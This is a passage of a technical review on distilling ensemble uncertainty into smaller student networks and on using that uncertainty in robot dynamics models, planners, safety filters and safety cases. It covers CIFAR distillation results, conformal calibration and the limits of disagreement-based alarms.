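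The published step size is η = 1/255. Taken literally, this changes the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by about a fiftieth of one brightness level on average. That seems too little to alter the predictions much, so the experiments may have scaled the step differently. Either way, the changed images look almost exactly like training images.

If the teacher and student match at two nearby points, their slopes between those points are also nearly the same. Nam and colleagues therefore describe their method as an efficient way to match the gradients of teacher and student, and they found that it brought the student's gradients closer to the teacher's. In a ReLU network, correct slopes at a training image give correct predictions throughout the linear region around it. Other regions have their own slopes, and the method doesn't constrain the slopes in the outermost regions, which determine the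 student's predictions as inputs move ever farther from the training data.

### Results with perturbed images

The student was a BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and each have a small set of multipliers for every layer. With four members, it needs about a quarter of the ensemble's storage. It still needs a separate pass for each member, so, unlike a Dirichlet student, it saves little computation.

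The table compares four-member teachers and students. The last score for each dataset is the number of separately trained networks that would reach the same negative log-likelihood.

| | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10, equivalent networks | CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100, equivalent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
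| Teacher | 94.4 | 0.167 | 4 | 82.5 | 0.661 | 4 |
| Student, labels only | 93.4 | 0.204 | 1.4 | 80.3 | 0.755 | 1.4 |
| Distilled | 94.0 | 0.188 | 2.0 | 80.5 | 0.744 | 1.6 |
| Distilled, random noise | 93.9 | 0.187 | 2.0 | 80.4 | 0.761 | 1.4 |
| Distilled, gradient method | 93.9 | 0.181 | 2.5 | 81.9 | 0.674 | 3.3 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation hardly improved on training with labels, while the gradient method closed about 84% of the gap in negative log-likelihood between the distilled student and the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method closed only a third of the gap. Its students' members also disagreed more on CIFAR-10 test images than those of a student trained by ordinary distillation.

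The kind of disagreement affects how well the student performs. Nam and colleagues also tried adversarial perturbations, which push an image towards a wrong prediction. With these, the CIFAR-10 student had an accuracy of 93.3% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.194, both worse than with no perturbation.

Results were less impressive on TinyImageNet, where negative log-likelihood improved only from 1.432 to 1.408 in a single run with a student smaller than the teacher's members. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't improve a student beyond what its capacity allows, and they call the lack of a theoretical guarantee its most critical limitation.

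### Kinds of input that nobody sampled

Nam and colleagues also tested their students on images that didn't resemble the perturbed ones. The first test used 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels.

| | CIFAR-10 corrupted, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 corrupted, calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100 corrupted, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 corrupted, calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.5 | 9.3 | 53.9 | 9.6 |
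| Distilled | 72.7 | 19.6 | 53.0 | 21.6 |
| Distilled, gradient method | 70.5 | 17.8 | 53.9 | 10.4 |

On CIFAR-100 images with unfamiliar corruptions, the student distilled with perturbations matched the teacher's accuracy and nearly matched its calibration. On CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar corruptions, a student distilled the same way still had almost twice the teacher's calibration error and was less accurate than the student distilled without perturbations.

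The second test used images of house numbers. The CIFAR-100 student's average entropy was 2.07 nats, close to the teacher's 2.09. This is encouraging because the transfer set contained nothing like a house number, but average entropy is only indirect evidence about disagreement.

Both remedies can therefore help with some kinds of input absent from the transfer set, but neither does so reliably. The tests also cover only small photographs and altered versions of them, with the same format and the same limits on pixel values as the training images. The results from translation students that detected unfamiliar text better than their teachers are also inconclusive, because much of the advantage came from the shape of the students' output distribution. In the 2025 experiments by Park, Nam and colleagues and by Park, Lee and colleagues, the transfer set also mattered, but the best choice depended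 on the student and the data.

A more demanding test would leave out one kind of input at a time. An engineer could collect ten kinds of unfamiliar image, put nine in the transfer set and compare the student's mutual information with the teacher's on the tenth, then repeat this for each kind. If the student matched the teacher much less closely on the excluded kinds than on the included ones, this would show that it had learned to assign uncertainty to particular kinds of image without learning how the ensemble extrapolates. Even a good result would apply only to inputs about as similar to the ten kinds as those kinds are to one another.

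## Distilled uncertainty in learned dynamics models and safety arguments

A learned dynamics model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and a proposed action. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces an imagined rollout, a forecast of many steps that the robot doesn't have to carry out. When the inputs are camera images, the model usually compresses them into a short vector, the latent state, and predicts future latent states. Such a model is often called a world model.

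Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, planned with an ensemble of five dynamics models. They trained each network on its own random resample of the recorded data to predict a Gaussian over the next state. Their planner generates candidate action sequences, rolls them out in the ensemble and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out only the first action, then plans again. On a simulated running robot, this needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model.

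Using an ensemble multiplies the computation needed for planning. Comparing 1,000 sequences of 20 actions takes 20,000 predictions per decision with one network, and 100,000 with an ensemble of five. A distilled student could remove most of this extra computation, but the planner would then rely on the student's uncertainty estimates.

### How planners and safety filters use disagreement

A planner can subtract the disagreement from the predicted reward as a penalty. If M members predict next states f_m(s, a) with average f̄(s, a), the penalised reward is

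$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

Here u is the epistemic part of the regression variance, summed over the components of the state, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. MOPO and MOReL, two methods for learning from recorded data, use such penalties to keep a policy away from states the data don't cover (*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, 2021). *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) combines a gradual penalty with a hard one.

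Disagreement can also cut off an imagined rollout, so that later steps don't build on an unreliable prediction. In a safety filter, it can trigger a fallback. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a small ensemble on the latent states of a frozen world model. Their disagreement score has the same form as mutual information but uses a different kind of entropy, which has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. The filter treats any transition whose score exceeds a threshold as a failure, like a collision. It learns from imagined rollouts which states lead to failure even if the robot acts as safely as it can. When a proposed action would bring the robot too close to such a state, a fallback policy takes over.

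Seo and colleagues measure disagreement about the transition because the predicted state alone can be misleading. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a certain obstacle. When the world model simulated this, it predicted that the car would jump from the obstacle to a safe place. The final state looked familiar, although the jump was impossible.

A plan's uncertainty also depends on how the members' errors add up over time. Suppose one member predicts that a robot moves 1.1 metres per step and another predicts 0.9 metres, so the standard deviation is 0.1 metres. Rollouts that stay with one member for 20 steps end at 22 and 18 metres, a standard deviation of 2 metres. If every step uses a randomly chosen member, the differences partly cancel and the standard deviation is only about 0.45 metres. Chua and colleagues tried both kinds of rollout and note that staying with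 one member fits an environment whose dynamics don't change.

A Gaussian student that samples new random numbers at every step would give the smaller value, even if its spread at each step were exact. Multi-head and latent factor students can avoid this because a rollout can use the same head or vector of factors throughout.

### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

In ordinary prediction, an error on a rare input matters only when that input occurs. But a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it favours inputs on which the model is too optimistic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising against a slightly wrong model can make it dangerously wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most.

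Suppose a model is right about 99% of possible plans, none of which can earn more than 10 points, and wrongly predicts 15 points for the other 1%. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans will almost certainly choose one with a wrong prediction, because 15 is the highest prediction. An uncertainty alarm might reject some of the plans with wrong predictions.

| Share of mistaken plans rejected | Chance that the planner chooses a mistaken plan |
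|---|---|
| 0% | More than 99.99% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

Here, an alarm that misses one mistaken plan in ten would still leave the planner choosing a mistaken plan in most decisions. Chua and colleagues' planner concentrates new candidates around earlier ones with high predicted rewards, which can lead it to mistaken plans faster than random search would.

A student's uncertainty can shrink towards zero far from the training data. If the predicted reward is also high there, a penalty based on the student's uncertainty won't keep the planner out.

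### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If the argument relies on a student's uncertainty to stop dangerous actions, it first needs a definition of the inputs for which that uncertainty is reliable. For a delivery robot, these might be limited to certain floors, loads up to 20 kilograms and speeds up to two metres per second. The definition can't depend only on the student's output, because inputs for which the student's uncertainty is wrongly low would then be included.

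In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter inside an ensemble of dynamics models to avoid both failures and transitions with high epistemic uncertainty. The filter kept the robot in the region where the model was certain, and new data collected there gradually enlarged that region. In simulations of a pole on a cart and a walking robot, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with the other methods they tested. They note that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the certain region. If a distilled student replaced the ensemble and its predicted disagreement were too low, the certain region would grow without any new data.

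The safety case also needs a bound on missed alarms. An alarm is missed when the model's error is too large for the robot to act safely but the uncertainty stays below the threshold. For a distilled student, the probability of a miss, given such an error, has an upper bound with two parts:

$$P(\text{student silent})\le P(\text{teacher silent})+P(\text{teacher alarms, student silent})$$

If the teacher misses 5% of the dangerous errors and the student fails to flag another 10% that the teacher catches, the student could miss up to 15%. Comparing the student with the teacher can only measure the 10%. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the teacher's misses by giving conditions under which an ensemble's disagreement stays above some positive level away from its training data. That level would also have to exceed the alarm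 threshold, and the result doesn't automatically apply to a student.

Finally, the bound has to hold for the inputs the planner chooses. A miss rate measured on random plans is weak evidence about a plan the search selects from 1,000 candidates. The evidence should therefore come from the complete system, with the planner using the student's uncertainty as it would in operation.

Some formal methods build the ensemble's spread into their guarantees. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses the variation between members to bound the model's error. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) certifies an action if a tube around the planned path meets the safety constraints and contains the system's actual path. If a student kept only 7% of the variance between members, a tube based on their standard deviation would shrink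 to about 26% of its proper width. A path could then pass the check even though the robot might leave the tube.

### A fallback threshold set on the teacher

Suppose an engineer sets a fallback threshold so that the teacher's disagreement stays below it on 95% of familiar transitions, then replaces the teacher with a student whose disagreement is 7% of the teacher's on most inputs. Hydra kept roughly this share of mutual information on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, though a dynamics student might keep more or less. The next table uses invented values in units of the teacher's threshold.

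| Transition | Teacher's disagreement | Student's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, typical | 0.30 | 0.021 |
| Familiar, 95th percentile | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Unfamiliar, fast turn | 4.00 | 0.280 |
| Unfamiliar, heavy load | 6.00 | 0.030 |

With the threshold at 1, the teacher triggers the fallback for both unfamiliar transitions and the student triggers it for neither. Even where the student keeps 7% of the teacher's disagreement, that disagreement would have to exceed 14 before the student triggered the fallback. In normal operation, the main sign of this failure would be the absence of the false alarms that the teacher would raise on 5% of familiar transitions.

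A penalty fails in the same way. Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 0.1, while a riskier plan has a predicted reward of 14 and a disagreement of 1. With λ = 5 and the teacher's disagreement, the penalized rewards are 9.5 and 9, so the planner picks the first plan. With a student that keeps 7% of the disagreement, they are about 9.97 and 13.65, so the planner picks the riskier plan.

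The engineer can correct the scale by setting a new threshold at 0.070, the student's own 95th percentile on familiar data. The student then triggers the fallback for the fast turn, but still not for the heavy load, where it kept only 0.5% of the teacher's disagreement. To catch the heavy load, the threshold would have to be below 0.030, which is so close to the typical value of 0.021 on familiar data that the robot would fall back during much of its ordinary work. The engineer can't discover the problem in advance from familiar data, because they contain no heavy loads.

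### Why conformal calibration doesn't close the gap

Conformal calibration is a more careful way to set the threshold. One collects n new transitions that the model didn't train on, computes their uncertainty scores and sorts them. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 transitions and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. If a new transition is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 are equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any distribution of scores and however good or bad the model is.

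Seo and colleagues had no examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they calibrated their filter on familiar ones. The calibration limits how often the filter rejects a familiar transition, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. A student that output random numbers could pass the same calibration, and would then accept about 95% of all transitions, familiar or not. Because successive steps of a rollout depend on one another, Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories, which they assume come from the same distribution as the training data.

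With examples of failures, one can instead calibrate the threshold to limit missed alarms. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes thresholds that keep the probability of accepting a failure below a chosen level, again under exchangeability. It also points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. A strict limit on accepted failures then forces the filter to reject safe states too.

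A planner breaks exchangeability because it chooses its inputs after calibration, using the model's own predictions. In the example with 1,000 plans, a threshold that accepts only 10% of randomly drawn mistaken plans still leads the planner to choose a mistaken plan in 63% of decisions.

Calibrating on the plans the planner chose would be better. But changing the threshold changes which plans it chooses, so the old calibration data no longer represent the new plans. Fixing the threshold and testing the complete system on new episodes would give a valid estimate of its failure rate. The estimate would hold only while the planner, the student and the range of environments stayed the same.

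### When the teacher's disagreement fails first

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement among five predictors ranks their prediction errors on a simulated running robot. The predictors had separate random starts but shared one frozen image encoder, so they weren't fully separate models. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a policy for the task chose the actions. With random actions, it was 0.027, and its 95% interval included zero. A follow-up varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from what the policy would produce.

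A perfect student of these predictors would have had the same weakness. The result leaves open whether an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off, because disagreement could be high on all the random actions and still rank them badly. The shared encoder may also have limited how much the predictors could disagree. A planner's actions differ from both random actions and a trained policy's, so it is unclear which of the two correlations better describes planning.

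Low ensemble disagreement at each step of a long rollout doesn't necessarily mean that the whole trajectory is accurate. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied a common type of recurrent world model and found that imagined rollouts drift towards latent states where the ensemble members agree. In tasks with frequent rewards, these states also seemed to have high predicted rewards, which would draw a planner towards them.

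Ensemble disagreement can also miss a change in the environment. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low across the whole state space, and the car collided with an obstacle under the existing safety filters, including the one by Seo and colleagues. The ensemble members had all learned the old speed, so their predictions agreed, and copying their disagreement more accurately would not have helped.

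### Heads and dropout in a dynamics model

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) compared two low-compute substitutes for an ensemble. The first model had one recurrent body and five heads, each trained on its own resample of the data during a warm-up phase. The second was a single network with Monte Carlo dropout, run ten times for each prediction. Neither model learned from a teacher ensemble.

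Training the dynamics model on long rollouts wastes computation early on, when most later steps are wrong. To avoid this, Zymla and colleagues stopped each batch of rollouts once its average uncertainty reached a threshold, but never before the fourth step. They took the threshold from the uncertainty at the second forecast step near the end of the warm-up.

The next table gives results for the heads on simulated data from a four-legged robot. Errors are root-mean-square errors on normalised states. The last column gives the number of rollout steps each method needed to reach the first method's 32-step accuracy.

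| Rollout length in training | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Eight steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Until the heads disagree | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Stopping rollouts when the heads disagreed cut the number of steps by 72% and gave the lowest error on long forecasts. With dropout, the method worked as intended only when each run switched off 80% of the units; at 10% and 40%, rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps. Even at 80%, the dropout model was less accurate than the heads for the same amount of computation.

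These results favour heads over dropout, but they are weak evidence that the heads disagree on the right inputs. Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from the adaptive runs and replayed them in new runs that ignored uncertainty. Accuracy differed by no more than the variation between runs, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. They state that their threshold has no coverage guarantee and isn't meant to certify rollouts in use.

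A second experiment used the heads' disagreement as a penalty while training a policy. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. Raising the penalty weight λ reduced the gap between imagined and simulated reward. Part of that reduction came from lower imagined reward, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean the robot performed better.

### The missing test of a distilled dynamics ensemble

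No published study appears to distil an ensemble of dynamics models into one student and test the student's uncertainty inside a planner or safety filter. Several methods come close. Seo and colleagues train an ensemble on the latent states of a frozen world model, but their filter still runs every member. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) simplifies planning by replacing the members' combined prediction with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, but it does not train a student.

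*EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several predictions from one model with different random noise and uses their variance in a planner, much as one would use a generative student. But the model is trained without a teacher ensemble, so it has no training signal for where separately trained networks disagree. If it learned its spread from recorded transitions, the variance may largely reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

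A direct test would be to run the same planner once with the teacher's uncertainty and once with the student's, after setting each threshold on the same familiar data. Researchers would then run the teacher on the plans chosen with the student and count how often the teacher's uncertainty exceeded its threshold when the student's did not. Comparing the number of collisions in the two conditions would show whether those misses mattered.

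### Checks around a student

As a safeguard, a separate density check could flag inputs far from the training data, whatever the student's uncertainty. Vakalis tested a related idea by giving equal weight to disagreement and a measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors slightly better on the models Vakalis developed it for. The next table shows rank correlations with error when Vakalis applied the rule unchanged to two other kinds of world model.

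| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

Adding distance made the ranking slightly worse both times, but none of these models was a distilled student. A density check might help more if the student had lost most of its teacher's disagreement, though that would need a separate test.

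*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a density check for a different purpose, to keep the robot from being too cautious. The method searches for the worst plausible outcome of each action, and the check excludes imagined states that look unlike the training data. The complete method reduced failures on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%, but this isn't evidence that a density check catches errors that an uncertainty signal missed. A check on imagined states would also miss a rollout that had drifted back to familiar states.

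Another safeguard is to keep the full ensemble and run it on only some inputs. For example, the student could score all 1,000 candidate plans, and the ensemble could check the highest-scoring one. With 20 actions per plan and five members, this adds 100 predictions to the student's 20,000. Each member should make its own rollout from the robot's real state, so that the check doesn't depend on states the student predicted. If the ensemble rejects the plan, the planner can try the next one, but many retries would amount to searching for a plan that the ensemble wrongly accepts. Switching to a fallback after a few rejections would be safer.

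Running the ensemble on a random sample of the chosen plans would take even less computation and would estimate how often the student misses the teacher's alarms. If the student matched all 300 alarms in an independent sample, one could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of the teacher's alarms under those conditions. But if the teacher raised an alarm on one plan in 100, collecting 300 alarms would take about 30,000 checks. Neither use of the ensemble helps with errors that the teacher misses.

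The robot can detect those errors by comparing each prediction with what happens next. Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one it computes from the next observation. It then evaluates the action using the least safe latent state within a certain radius of the next prediction. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

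The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which widens it after each miss and narrows it otherwise. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from the target α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\eta}{T\eta}$$

where η is the size of each adjustment. This holds without exchangeability, even if a planner chooses the inputs. But it limits only the average over time. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, up to 29% of the first 100 steps could be misses, and they could all come just before a collision. The guarantee also requires that the radius can grow without limit. Cao and Bansal cap it to avoid excessive caution and set the cap on earlier trajectories, so their guarantee for the capped version assumes exchangeability again. And the robot has to take at least one badly predicted step before the filter can react, which is too late if that step causes the accident.
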